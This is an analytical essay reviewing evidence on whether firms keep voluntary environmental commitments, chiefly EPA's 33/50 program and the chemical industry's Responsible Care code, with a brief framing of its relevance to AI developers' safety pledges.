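# Which costly commitments firms keep: evidence from voluntary environmental programs and its bearing on AI developers

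## Voluntary environmental programs and the cost of keeping a promise

In a voluntary environmental program, firms commit to environmental action that no law requires. A manufacturer may promise to halve its releases of a toxic solvent, use less energy, or follow its trade association's code of practice. Governments and industries began setting up many such programs from the late 1980s, often for pollutants that were not yet regulated. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) estimates that there were perhaps 200 state and federal programs in the United States and more than 300 programs in the European Union. By 1998, more than 7,000 companies, local governments and other organizations took part in US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programs alone, according to Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*.

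Three examples show the range of these programs. In 1991, EPA's 33/50 program began with a challenge to companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were a 33 percent cut from 1988 levels by the end of 1992 and a 50 percent cut by the end of 1995. Responsible Care is a chemical-industry code of practice that began in Canada in the mid-1980s and became a condition of membership in the industry's main US trade association in 1989. EPA started Climate Leaders in 2002 and invited companies in any industry to set their own goals for greenhouse gas emissions.

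Companies that train the most capable AI models now make similar promises, to test for dangerous abilities and to have safeguards ready before release. The old question of which promises firms keep therefore has a new audience. The usual answer from the environmental record, that firms keep the cheap promises and drop the costly ones, is plausible but conflates several things that researchers have had to separate.

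### Four forms of program

Researchers mostly sort these programs by who writes the terms. The common scheme has three classes, one of which covers everything that industry does without government. That class is worth splitting, because a promise that fifty competitors make together can fail for different reasons than one that a single company makes alone.

In the United States, the most common form is a government program in which an agency sets the terms and any firm can choose whether to accept them. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, counted over 50 federal voluntary initiatives, most of them of this form. Some set the same target for every member. Others, such as EPA's WasteWise program on solid waste, name a few broad aims and let each member decide how far to go. The agency then doesn't need to know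 every firm's costs, but a firm can choose a goal it would have reached anyway. Members get technical help and good publicity, and a member that misses its goal seldom risks more than its membership.

A trade association code covers the members of one industry. Nash found in *Industry Codes of Practice* that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written one for environmental management. The best known came from chemicals, oil and forestry. The public distrusted these industries, which sell mainly to other manufacturers, so people tended not to distinguish between companies, and one company's spill damaged the reputation of the rest. Codes usually prescribe management practices and let each member decide how much it pollutes, partly because antitrust law makes American competitors wary of agreeing on specific outcomes. Associations also depend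 on their members' dues, and a member who feels pushed can leave.

Negotiated agreements are more common in Europe. A government and a firm, or a whole sector, agree on a target and a timetable, often on the understanding that regulation will follow if the target is missed. Some are binding contracts, as Harrison notes of the Dutch covenants in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*. American agencies have found such agreements difficult to negotiate. Under Project XL, EPA offered firms relief from existing rules in return for better overall performance. Intel's agreement took 17 months, more than 100 official meetings and $588,000 to negotiate, according to Brouhle and colleagues.

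A firm can also make a pledge alone. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* gives the example of McDonald's, which replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging. Surveys tend to leave out pledges of this kind. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, did so because most large companies by then drew up their plans under an international or European management standard. Brouhle and colleagues excluded the in-house waste programs of 3M and Dow Chemical because no agreement bound the firms. These omissions make it harder to apply the findings to AI, where a developer's published safety policy is usually a pledge made alone.

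### What a cut costs

Abatement cost is what a firm spends or forgoes to cut its pollution, minus any savings from the cut. Those savings can eventually exceed the spending, as they did at Ilco Unican, which stamps more than 1.5 million blank keys a day. The company used to remove oil from the keys with a halogenated solvent. It switched to an oil that washes off in hot water and bought a new washer, which cut its solvent use by more than 200,000 pounds a year. P2 InfoHouse's *Solvent Reduction Case Studies* reports savings of more than $110,000 a year and a payback period of about one year.

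Economists call such cuts "no regrets" measures. Börkey and Lévêque thought most industry codes existed largely to advertise these measures to officials and the public.

A firm eventually runs out of cheap ways to cut pollution. The economics handbook EconPort describes how marginal abatement cost, the cost of preventing one more ton of pollution, is low at first, when a firm can fix leaks and stop wasting materials, and climbs steeply as less pollution remains. By then the plant may need equipment that yields nothing it can sell, such as a scrubber, which washes pollutants out of exhaust gas. The company has to buy the scrubber, power it and dispose of what it collects. In *Exploring the Locus of Profitable Pollution Reduction*, King and Lenox (2002) found strong evidence that firms gain financially from preventing waste in the first place, but no evidence that they gain from other ways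 of reducing pollution, such as treating waste on site.

The International Energy Agency's figures for methane from oil, gas and coal operations show the same curve across a whole industry. According to the agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* (2026), existing technology could prevent nearly 85 million of the 124 million tonnes that these operations release each year. Preventing more than 35 million of those tonnes would cost nothing on balance at 2025 prices, because the captured gas is worth more than the equipment costs to install and run. Preventing the other 50 million or so would cost money. Companies with commitments to near-zero emissions now produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, but the agency sees no sign that total energy-related methane emissions have fallen.

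Researchers disagree about why firms forgo apparently profitable pollution cuts. King and Lenox argue that managers underestimate the value of waste prevention. Boyd (1998), in *Searching for the Profit in Pollution Prevention*, studied failed prevention projects and concluded that managers understood the finances but the projects failed because of unsolved technical problems. Boyd's sample was very small, but if the conclusion holds more widely, some cuts that look cheap to outsiders are not. Costs also vary between firms that emit the same pollutant, so the same target can be much more expensive for some members of a program than for others.

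### Joining, keeping and changing

People who disagree about whether a program worked are often talking about different things: who joined, who kept the promise, or whether the program changed anything.

In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) warns that firms are unlikely to join a voluntary program if their private costs exceed their private benefits, even where society as a whole would gain. In the studies that Coglianese and Nash review, firms that join tend to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than those that don't. Few firms join. EPA's flagship program, Performance Track, offered recognition and lighter oversight to facilities that went beyond their legal duties. At its peak in 2008 it had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have applied. A program's total effect is roughly the number of participants times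 the average change in each, so such low participation severely limits what it can achieve.

Often nobody records whether members keep their promises. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring. Where officials have checked, the results have sometimes been poor. For example, EPA's Inspector General found that many Performance Track members had not met their commitments.

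Besides missing a target, a firm can let a commitment lapse (end unfulfilled) less visibly by withdrawing it, weakening it or no longer reporting on it. In 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own five-year goals for cutting the releases they declare to the Toxics Release Inventory, the US public register to which industrial plants must report releases of listed chemicals each year. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) reports that all 53 participants submitted a progress report for their first full year and 42 did for the next. The other 11 may have kept cutting their releases, but they submitted no progress reports that year to show it.

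Whether a program changed what firms did is a separate question from whether they kept their promises. A firm can keep a promise to make cuts it would have made anyway, or miss its target and still pollute less than it otherwise would have. A program can also affect firms that don't join. Griffiths and colleagues found that air emissions fell significantly at the plants Ohio invited to its program, whether or not they joined, although participants made larger cuts than non-participants in emissions subject to the Clean Air Act. Managers may have taken the invitation as a hint that compulsory cuts would follow.

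For many programs, nobody can tell whether membership improved firms' environmental performance. EPA collected data on the performance of Performance Track's members but not on trends among non-members. Coglianese complains in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that EPA therefore could never demonstrate any improvement that companies would not have made anyway.

### Ten paint factories

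A hypothetical example shows why the effect of a voluntary program is hard to measure. Ten paint factories each emit 100 tons of solvent a year, and four of them join a new state program. Five years later, each member emits 60 tons a year and each non-member emits 80. The state agency announces that members have cut their emissions by 40 percent, or 160 tons a year.

Judging the program requires an estimate of what its members would have emitted without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use the non-members for comparison. The six non-members cut 20 tons each, perhaps because solvent had become more expensive. If the four members would also have cut 20 tons each without the program, it accounts for the other 20 tons that each of them cut, or 80 tons in total.

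But the members chose to join, so they may have differed from non-members from the start, a problem called self-selection. Suppose three of the four had ordered water-based production lines before the agency announced anything. Those three would have come down to 60 tons without the program, and the fourth would have ended at 80, like the non-members. The program would then account for 20 tons, an eighth of what the agency announced.

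The comparison with non-members can also understate a program's effect. If the four members had old plants that would have stayed at 100 tons without the agency's technical help, the program accounts for all 160 tons, but the comparison finds only half of them. Harrison describes this argument among analysts of the energy conservation programs of the 1970s. Understatement seemed the greater risk where a program paid subsidies that firms could not claim if they had already done the work. Without subsidies, those firms could join and take credit for that work, so overstatement was more likely. Most of the newer programs pay no subsidy.

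Researchers try to make the comparison fairer by matching each member with a non-member that was similar beforehand, for instance in industry and size, to see how the two changed. This accounts only for differences that the data record, so it can miss something like an order for new equipment, which seldom appears in a public register.

Now suppose the agency's announcement persuades the state legislature to drop a bill on solvents. All ten factories benefit, including the six that never joined the program. Those six are free riding, because they share the program's benefit without paying for it. A factory that joins for the certificate and changes nothing is doing much the same. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) traces the problem to reputation. Outsiders struggle to tell clean firms from dirty ones in the same industry, so an accident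 at one plant damages every company's reputation, and one company's spending on safety protects its competitors too. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay. Some will still pay if they would lose more than most should the effort collapse.

The dropped bill also changes the counterfactual. Harrison argues that when a voluntary program replaces regulation, the fair comparison is with what the regulation would have achieved. If the bill would have brought every factory down to 50 tons, the ten would now emit 500 tons in total instead of 720. In that case, the program has left the air dirtier than the bill would have, even though all its members cut their pollution.

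### A rule for when a firm keeps its word

Harrison gives three reasons why a profit-seeking firm might cut pollution voluntarily. The cut saves money, or customers, investors and workers press for it, or it helps to keep regulation and lawsuits away. The same considerations bear on whether a firm sticks to a promise it has already made, and they fit into one line. A firm keeps a commitment when

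c ≤ s + q·r + d·L

Here c is the yearly cost of the commitment and s is the yearly savings from it, so c − s is the abatement cost. q is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and r is what the firm loses if they do. The last term represents regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary action falls short. In that term, d is how much a breach raises the probability of regulation, and L is what that regulation would cost the firm.

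The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. They compare a solvent change like Ilco Unican's with a scrubber.

| | Solvent change | Scrubber, weak threat | Scrubber, strong threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, c | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Savings, s | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss if noticed, q·r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of regulation, d·L | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | 0.15 × 40 = 6.0 |
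| s + q·r + d·L | 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Outcome | Firm keeps it | Commitment lapses | Firm keeps it |

The firm keeps its promise to change solvents, but only by a margin of 0.2. If outsiders could never notice a breach, the right-hand side would fall to 1.9 and the firm would break this cheap promise too. It keeps the scrubber promise only if a breach raises the probability of regulation by more than 13.75 percentage points. It therefore breaks that promise when the increase is one point and keeps it when the increase is 15, although the scrubber costs the same in both cases.

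Firms can free ride because each counts only its own share of the damage in d·L. Suppose ten firms have each promised to install a scrubber, and each breach raises the chance of an industry-wide rule by two percentage points. A firm that breaks its promise faces an expected loss of 0.02 × 40, or 0.8, which is far too little to deter it. But the combined expected loss to all ten firms from that one breach is 8.0, more than the scrubber costs. All ten would be better off if they could bind one another. Trade association codes are meant to do this, but they have few means of enforcement.

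The rule is an aid to reading the studies, not a finding. Outsiders can seldom measure q, r or d, so one can make the inequality fit any outcome after the fact, for example by inferring from a kept expensive promise that the threat must have been strong. The rule is useful only where a study has separate evidence on at least one of these terms. It also leaves out non-financial motives. Coglianese and Nash report that Performance Track's members differed from non-members in how strongly their managers backed the idea and how closely the organization tied its identity to environmental excellence. Finally, c changes over time. A firm that has already bought its scrubber weighs only the cost of running it, so a firm may be most likely to break an expensive promise before it has spent the money.

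Looking at cost alone can also mislead because c, q and d probably rise and fall together. A large, dirty plant pays more for its scrubber than a small one, but neighbors and regulators also watch it more closely, so all three may be high at once. Among plants like that, firms could keep costly promises about as often as cheap ones, in which case a study that compared only costs and lapses would find no pattern.

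## The 33/50 program: statistical comparisons of participants and non-participants

EPA's 33/50 program is one of the few voluntary programs in which researchers can observe non-members as well as members. Economists have compared the two groups for more than twenty years, mostly with the same data, and still disagree about whether members cut their pollution because they joined.

### What members agreed to

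EPA opened the program in early 1991 with letters to the chief executives of the companies that released most of the 17 chemicals, which included benzene, lead, mercury and the solvent toluene. It invited more companies over the next few years. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, count 10,167 invited firms, of which 1,294 joined. The firms that joined produced 59 percent of all releases of these chemicals in 1990.

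The 33 and 50 percent goals applied to the national total, not to individual firms. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, explain that EPA did not require members to set numerical targets or penalize them for leaving. Members did have to file a plan, and Innes and Sam report that more than 82 percent included a specific target. In return, EPA offered technical help and publicity. A company got a certificate for joining and could earn another by eliminating its releases or cutting them by more than 100 million pounds.

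The design also kept the cost of membership down. Members could choose which of the 17 chemicals to cut, whether released to air, water or land, so they could start with the cheapest cuts. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) point out in *Is there Life after Death?* that EPA had also picked chemicals it thought industry could feasibly reduce. The program is therefore a poor test of whether firms keep promises that are expensive from the start.

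### The Toxics Release Inventory and the 1988 baseline

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people. The inventory covered more than 320 chemicals and counted both what plants released and what they sent elsewhere. Plants compile their own figures, but reporting is mandatory, began before the 33/50 program, and works the same way for plants inside and outside it.

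Publishing the figures also changed firms' behavior, which makes the effect of 33/50 harder to isolate, because many firms had reasons to cut emissions before EPA invited them to. When Monsanto learned from the first reports that it was one of the country's largest polluters, it pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 percent by the end of 1992, although it was breaking no rule. Citizen groups then bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times naming the top ten corporate polluters of land, water and air, and companies that featured prominently in it went straight to EPA with pledges. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason describe both cases in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (Resources, 1994).

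EPA sent the first letters in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so any cuts that firms made in 1989 and 1990 counted toward the program's goals. In the plant data that Bi and Khanna (2008) assembled for *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 57.6 percent between 1988 and 1995. But they had already fallen by 29.5 percent by 1991, close to the interim goal of 33 percent. From 1991 to 1995, they fell by about 40 percent. EPA announced that the 50 percent goal had been reached in 1994, a year early. Because progress was measured from 1988, the country could have come close to that goal even if the program had changed very little.

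A fairer baseline is hard to determine. Arora and Cason calculate that releases of the program's chemicals fell by 16 percent between 1988 and 1990, while releases of other chemicals in the inventory fell by 24 percent. The next year the pattern reversed: releases of the program's chemicals fell by 21 percent and releases of the others by 8 percent. Arora and Cason credit the program with this change. But Innes and Sam look for effects only from 1992 onward, because firms joined late in 1991. If they are right about the timing, much of the 1991 fall came before firms had joined, though some firms may have started cutting releases when the letter arrived.

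### Who joined

Arora and Cason studied more than 7,000 firms, 1,100 of which had joined, and found that firms were more likely to join if they released more of the targeted chemicals or had more employees. EPA's outreach also mattered. It consulted extensively with the first 555 companies it invited, and at one point as many as 60 percent of them were participating. It had much less contact with the roughly 6,000 companies it invited later, and fewer than 15 percent of them participated.

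Large emitters might have joined because they could cut emissions cheaply, because the public was watching them, or because they feared regulators. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Nobody in this literature observed what cutting releases would have cost each firm. The closest substitute is Arora and Cason's release intensity, the amount a firm releases relative to its sales. They reason that a firm with high intensity would pay more, relative to its sales, to switch to other chemicals and processes. In some circumstances such firms were less likely to join, which suggests that cost deterred them.

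A firm's earlier cuts might also be evidence about cost, but the results conflict. In Innes and Sam's sample, members had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, and non-members by 35.5 percent. This counts against the suspicion that firms joined mainly to claim credit for old cuts. It could mean that members still had cheap cuts left to make, or that they had put off expensive ones. Vidovic and Khanna found the opposite pattern among 8,583 individual plants, where those that had already reduced their releases were more likely to join.

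The evidence is mixed on whether public visibility led firms to join. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and concluded that public recognition was a strong incentive to join. Sam, Innes and Khanna (2006), in *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?*, note that several later studies did not find that firms selling directly to consumers were more likely to join, though one would expect these firms to value recognition most. Innes and Sam found that firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with many members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. In their fullest model, firms in industries targeted by a consumer boycott were also more likely to join, although no firm in the sample was itself a target.

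Fear of regulators is the motive for joining with the most consistent support. In Innes and Sam's sample, the average member underwent 13.5 clean-air inspections in 1989 and 1990, against 2.6 for the average non-member. About 42 percent of members had faced an enforcement action, against 10 percent of non-members. Members also had nearly seven times as many employees, so some of this gap reflects size. With releases and employment held constant, a past enforcement action still raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Khanna and Damon likewise found that firms joined partly to avoid future liabilities and compliance costs. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had classed the program's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and firms expected binding standards for them by about 2000.

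Firms that joined may have faced less regulatory scrutiny, although EPA insisted that they would not. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 percent. Arora and Cason found no sign of favoritism in an earlier, much smaller check. Eight of the 23 companies that EPA fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993 were members, and those eight paid the highest fines. I give Innes and Sam's estimates more weight because the two results concern different laws and the check on fines did not account for how large or polluting the members were.

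The data can thus separate a firm's enforcement record from its size and the volume of its releases. Among large emitters, they can't separate the low cost of cutting releases from public visibility, because a firm with high releases has more pounds to cut and also ranks higher in the newspapers' lists. The pattern among firms also doesn't carry over to their plants. Vidovic and Khanna found that, within companies that had joined, a plant's total toxic releases helped predict whether it signed up, but past inspections and enforcement were of little predictive use. Pressure from regulators may have influenced headquarters more than plant managers.

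### Estimates of the program's effect

In the raw totals, whether members cut their releases more than non-members depends on which firms one counts. Vidovic and Khanna report that among all the firms in EPA's data, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 41.8 percent for members and 30.4 percent for non-members between 1991 and 1995. In their own sample of publicly traded firms, for which financial data exist, releases fell by 42.4 percent for members and 43.6 percent for non-members.

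Most of the studies then correct for self-selection in two steps. Researchers first estimate how likely each firm was to join, based on factors such as its size and past inspections, and then use that estimate to adjust the comparison of releases. To do this convincingly, they need a factor that made firms more likely to join but was otherwise unrelated to their releases. They usually use whether EPA invited the firm in its first round, but EPA began with the biggest polluters, so an early invitation also reflects how much a firm was already releasing.

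Two of the six results in the table come from Vidovic and Khanna, who compared firms in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007) and plants in a later study. The effect size for Bi and Khanna comes from their 2008 draft. The final version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), again found significantly faster cuts among participants. The results of Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study come from a summary by Sam and colleagues.

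| Study | Sample | Estimated effect of participation |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1991–93 | Significant fall, of less than 19 percent according to Innes and Sam |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants in eight industries, 15 of the 17 chemicals | Falls in paper and fabricated metals, rises in chemicals and primary metals, no clear effect in the other four |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Firms in 19 manufacturing groups, 1991–95 | None beyond the general trend |
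| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing firms, 1989–95 | Fall equal to more than 45 percent of members' 1990 releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants of 197 member firms, 1991–95 | No clear effect |
| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants, 1991–95 | Annual rate of reduction 35 percent higher |

The 2011 study found no clear effect, but its estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect was close to zero, because only 126 of the 2,034 plants had signed up. In the first of Vidovic and Khanna's three main models, participation is associated with releases about 43 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 75 percent lower to 29 percent higher. One of the other two models shows a larger, statistically significant reduction. Their conclusion that participation made no difference is therefore stronger than their estimates justify.

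Innes and Sam's large estimate may fit a few large polluters much better than the typical member. They measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, whereas the two plant studies used logarithms, which measure proportional change. Companies that release a great deal therefore influence Innes and Sam's result far more than those that release little.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define a participant. EPA recognized a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, 1,268 member companies owned more than 5,800 plants, of which 1,033 had joined. Studies that count every plant of a member company as a participant therefore mislabel more than four in five of these plants.

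If participation speeds up cuts by 35 percent at 18 percent of a company's plants and has no effect at the rest, the average effect across all its plants is about 6 percent. Bi and Khanna got almost exactly that figure when they reran their analysis counting every plant of a member company as a participant. Company-level studies could easily miss an effect that small, although this doesn't explain how Innes and Sam found such a large one.

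The plant studies also use different comparison groups. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that signed up with other plants owned by member companies, because EPA's publicity went to the company and left an individual plant with little to gain from signing. This comparison tests whether a plant's own commitment matters once its company has joined. If headquarters responded to the program by ordering cuts at every plant, both groups would improve and the comparison would show no difference. Bi and Khanna compared participating plants with all other eligible plants, including those of companies that had stayed out, which comes closer to measuring what the program achieved.

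Yet the comparison group can't be the whole explanation, because Vidovic and Khanna also tried the broader group. Among 8,583 eligible plants, releases fell by 50.9 percent at participating plants and by 38.6 percent at the others, but they found no significant effect of participation once they applied their model. They then used Bi and Khanna's statistical method on their own data and found that participants' releases had, if anything, risen. The remaining gap must come from how the two teams assembled their data, but neither paper identifies the specific cause.

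Another dispute concerns the general downward trend. Bi and Khanna explain that the effect Khanna and Damon found vanished in Vidovic and Khanna's 2007 study, which allowed for cuts before 1991 and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Allowing for common changes is reasonable because the publicity around the inventory reached members and non-members alike. But it can also hide a real effect. Arora and Cason found that non-members also sped up their cuts in the program's chemicals after it began, perhaps because substitutes had become easier to get. If the program helped cause this, subtracting the common trend removes part of the program's effect. Innes and Sam also allowed for yearly changes and still found a large effect, so this choice doesn't settle the matter either.

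Finally, two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required industry to phase them out by 1996. A company could join 33/50, stop using a solvent it had to give up anyway, and report a large voluntary cut. According to Bi and Khanna, these two chemicals made up about 14 percent of releases in 1988, and their releases fell by 86 percent, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent. On those figures, the two chemicals accounted for roughly a quarter of the total reduction.

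Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the treaty and found that participation was associated with higher releases in the chemical industry, whereas Khanna and Damon had found a decrease. The phase-out may not explain the reversal, because the two studies also covered different years and Gamper-Rabindran had to assume that every plant of a member company took part. Bi and Khanna tested the two ozone-depleting chemicals separately from the other 15 and found slightly larger effects for the 15. Non-members were also giving up the ozone-depleting chemicals, which left little room for members to cut them further than non-members did.

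Gamper-Rabindran also found that the effect differed by industry and between releases to air, water and other media, and that some of the apparent cuts may have come from recycling. The totals in these studies cover releases and waste sent for treatment or disposal, but not waste sent for recycling. A plant that began sending its used solvent to a recycler could therefore report lower releases while using as much solvent as before. That may still benefit the neighbors, but EPA had wanted firms to avoid creating the waste.

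The results best fit a real effect concentrated among companies that joined early. Bi and Khanna found that plants that joined in 1991 made much larger cuts than other plants, while later joiners did no better than non-participants. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and skeptics can still cite the failed replication. Resources (2007) reviewed 33/50 alongside other voluntary programs and found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvement.

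### After the program ended

EPA ended 33/50 in 1995, along with its certificates and publicity. Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants until 2013 to see whether participants' reductions lasted. They compared the change in participants' toxicity-weighted releases since 1988–90 with the change at other plants. By this measure, participation lowered releases by 25 percent during the program, 33 percent from 1996 to 2004 and 28 percent from 2005 to 2013. The differences between the three periods could be due to chance, so the gap that opened during the program seems to have lasted without growing.

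Their other methods gave very different estimates. When they used EPA's first round of invitations to correct for self-selection, they estimated a reduction of 66 percent during the program and more than 90 percent afterward. They defend this correction by saying that EPA chose the first 600 companies from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, not for their emissions. Both Innes and Sam (as one pair) and Vidovic and Khanna (as another) say that EPA chose the companies with the highest releases. If so, the correction is unreliable. A third method gave much smaller effects but failed a standard test of validity.

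Hoang and colleagues also found that participants' releases of chemicals outside the program were 10 percent lower during the program, 26 percent lower in the following period and 58 percent lower after 2004. They suggest that firms applied what they had learned from 33/50 more widely. But it would be odd for a program to have its largest effect on chemicals it never covered, a decade after it closed. Participants' releases may have been following a different trend for other reasons, and if so, those reasons may also explain some of the lasting gap in the program's own chemicals.

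Some evidence suggests how the program could have had a lasting effect. Sam and colleagues studied 107 large companies and found that members were more likely to adopt total quality environmental management, a system that treats pollution as a defect in production. Companies that adopted it released less pollution, and membership was associated with lower releases both during the program and afterward. Hoang and colleagues found that participants also took more steps to prevent waste at its source, although this difference faded over time. They cite a 2013 study by Innes, Sam and a co-author, which found that members filed more environmental patents during the program and fewer after it ended.

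### Evidence about cost

The most direct evidence on cost comes from company accounts. Khanna and Damon found that membership lowered chemical firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. This suggests that cutting releases cost members money at first but may have paid for itself later, for example through lower liabilities or compliance costs. However, the finding covers only a few years in one industry, the same one in which Gamper-Rabindran found that participation went with higher releases.

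Other evidence suggests that the cuts were cheap. Innes and Sam found that 70 to 85 percent of the program's effect came in 1992, its first full year, as one would expect if firms made the easy changes and then stopped. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, a later study of the program, found that participants were 38 percent more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. King and Lenox found this kind of cut to be profitable. But quick cuts aren't necessarily cheap, since a firm worried about its next inspection might also pay for an expensive change in the first year.

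The lasting gap after 1995 doesn't show whether participants kept a costly commitment. A plant that saves money by replacing a solvent has no reason to switch back, so a cheap cut can last for decades without any promise. An expensive cut can also last once the firm has paid for the equipment. Telling the two apart would require knowing what each plant changed and what it spent each year to maintain the change.

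These studies also compare members with non-members rather than checking whether each member kept its own promise. Their averages therefore combine firms that met demanding targets with firms that promised little and firms that quietly gave up. Most of the plans that members filed contained a specific target, so a researcher could compare each target with the firm's later reports to the inventory and see whether firms missed the expensive targets more often.

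## Responsible Care: an industry code tested against emissions and accidents

While EPA ran 33/50, the chemical industry ran its own program, Responsible Care. Economists have evaluated both programs with the same inventory of toxic releases, but for Responsible Care they have also counted accidents at members' plants. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas toxic air emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Comparing the two outcomes is therefore a rough test of whether firms keep the parts of a promise that benefit them.

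### What members agreed to do

Large chemical companies wanted a common code because they couldn't repair their reputations alone. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada polled people at different distances from its plants. *Responsible Care*, by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), reports that people within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the whole industry. In the United States, the share of people who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox (2000).

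The Canadian chemical industry's trade association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. The association made the statement compulsory in 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, and later added detailed codes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted its own version in October 1989 and required every member to follow it.

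The American code contains more than 100 management practices covering process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, pollution, transport and dealings with customers. On pollution, it requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but doesn't specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them." Its policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. The Canadian association's officials saw expulsion as a dilemma because an expelled company could still damage the industry's reputation, and its former colleagues would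 have lost their influence over it. Any pressure came from other executives, who met regularly and could embarrass a company that lagged behind.

Responsible Care members had not promised to cut pollution by any particular amount, so they could hardly break their promise on it. Researchers instead ask whether members' plants became cleaner or safer than they would have been without the code.

### Scoring a plant against its industry

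King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms, using inventory reports from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox first weighted releases by toxicity. For each chemical, EPA sets how large an accidental spill must be before a plant has to report it. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for relatively benign ones such as isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox divided each release by its chemical's threshold, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then added up the weighted releases of the 246 chemicals that stayed on the inventory throughout.

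Next they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given industry would normally emit:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here E* is the plant's predicted emissions and s is its size, measured by employees. King and Lenox estimated the three coefficients separately for each narrow industry in each year. A plant's score is its actual emissions minus E*, standardized, so a plant that emits more than expected has a positive score. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

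This method doesn't penalize a company for being large or for making a product that is dirty to produce. But it only compares a plant with others in its industry, so if every plant halved its emissions, every score would stay the same.

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, specialized in chemicals or had a better-known name. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies and brands they recognized.) These firms had the most to lose if the industry as a whole had a bad reputation. Members also tended to operate in dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than others in the same branch. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had the most to learn from the code and the most use for it as cover, since a company facing a lawsuit could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

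### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox compared members' and non-members' improvement from 1990 to 1996 in four ways. A negative figure in the table means members improved more slowly. The ranges are based on King and Lenox's reported standard errors.

| Comparison | Members' extra improvement per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, basic model | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
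| Firms, fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Plants, basic model | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to 0.032 |

The gaps are small compared with the standard deviation of firms' scores, which was 0.8. In the raw data, members improved almost exactly as fast as non-members. Members come out slower in the basic model mainly because they started out dirtier, and dirty firms usually improve faster than clean ones, so by only keeping pace they improved less than the model predicted.

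Whether that expectation was fair depends on why dirty firms improve. They may have more inexpensive emission cuts left to make, or they may have had a bad year, with an accidental release that didn't recur. If members scored badly for a lasting reason, such as making products that the industry categories don't distinguish, they would have had no bad year to recover from, and the basic model would wrongly count the lack of a rebound as a failure to improve.

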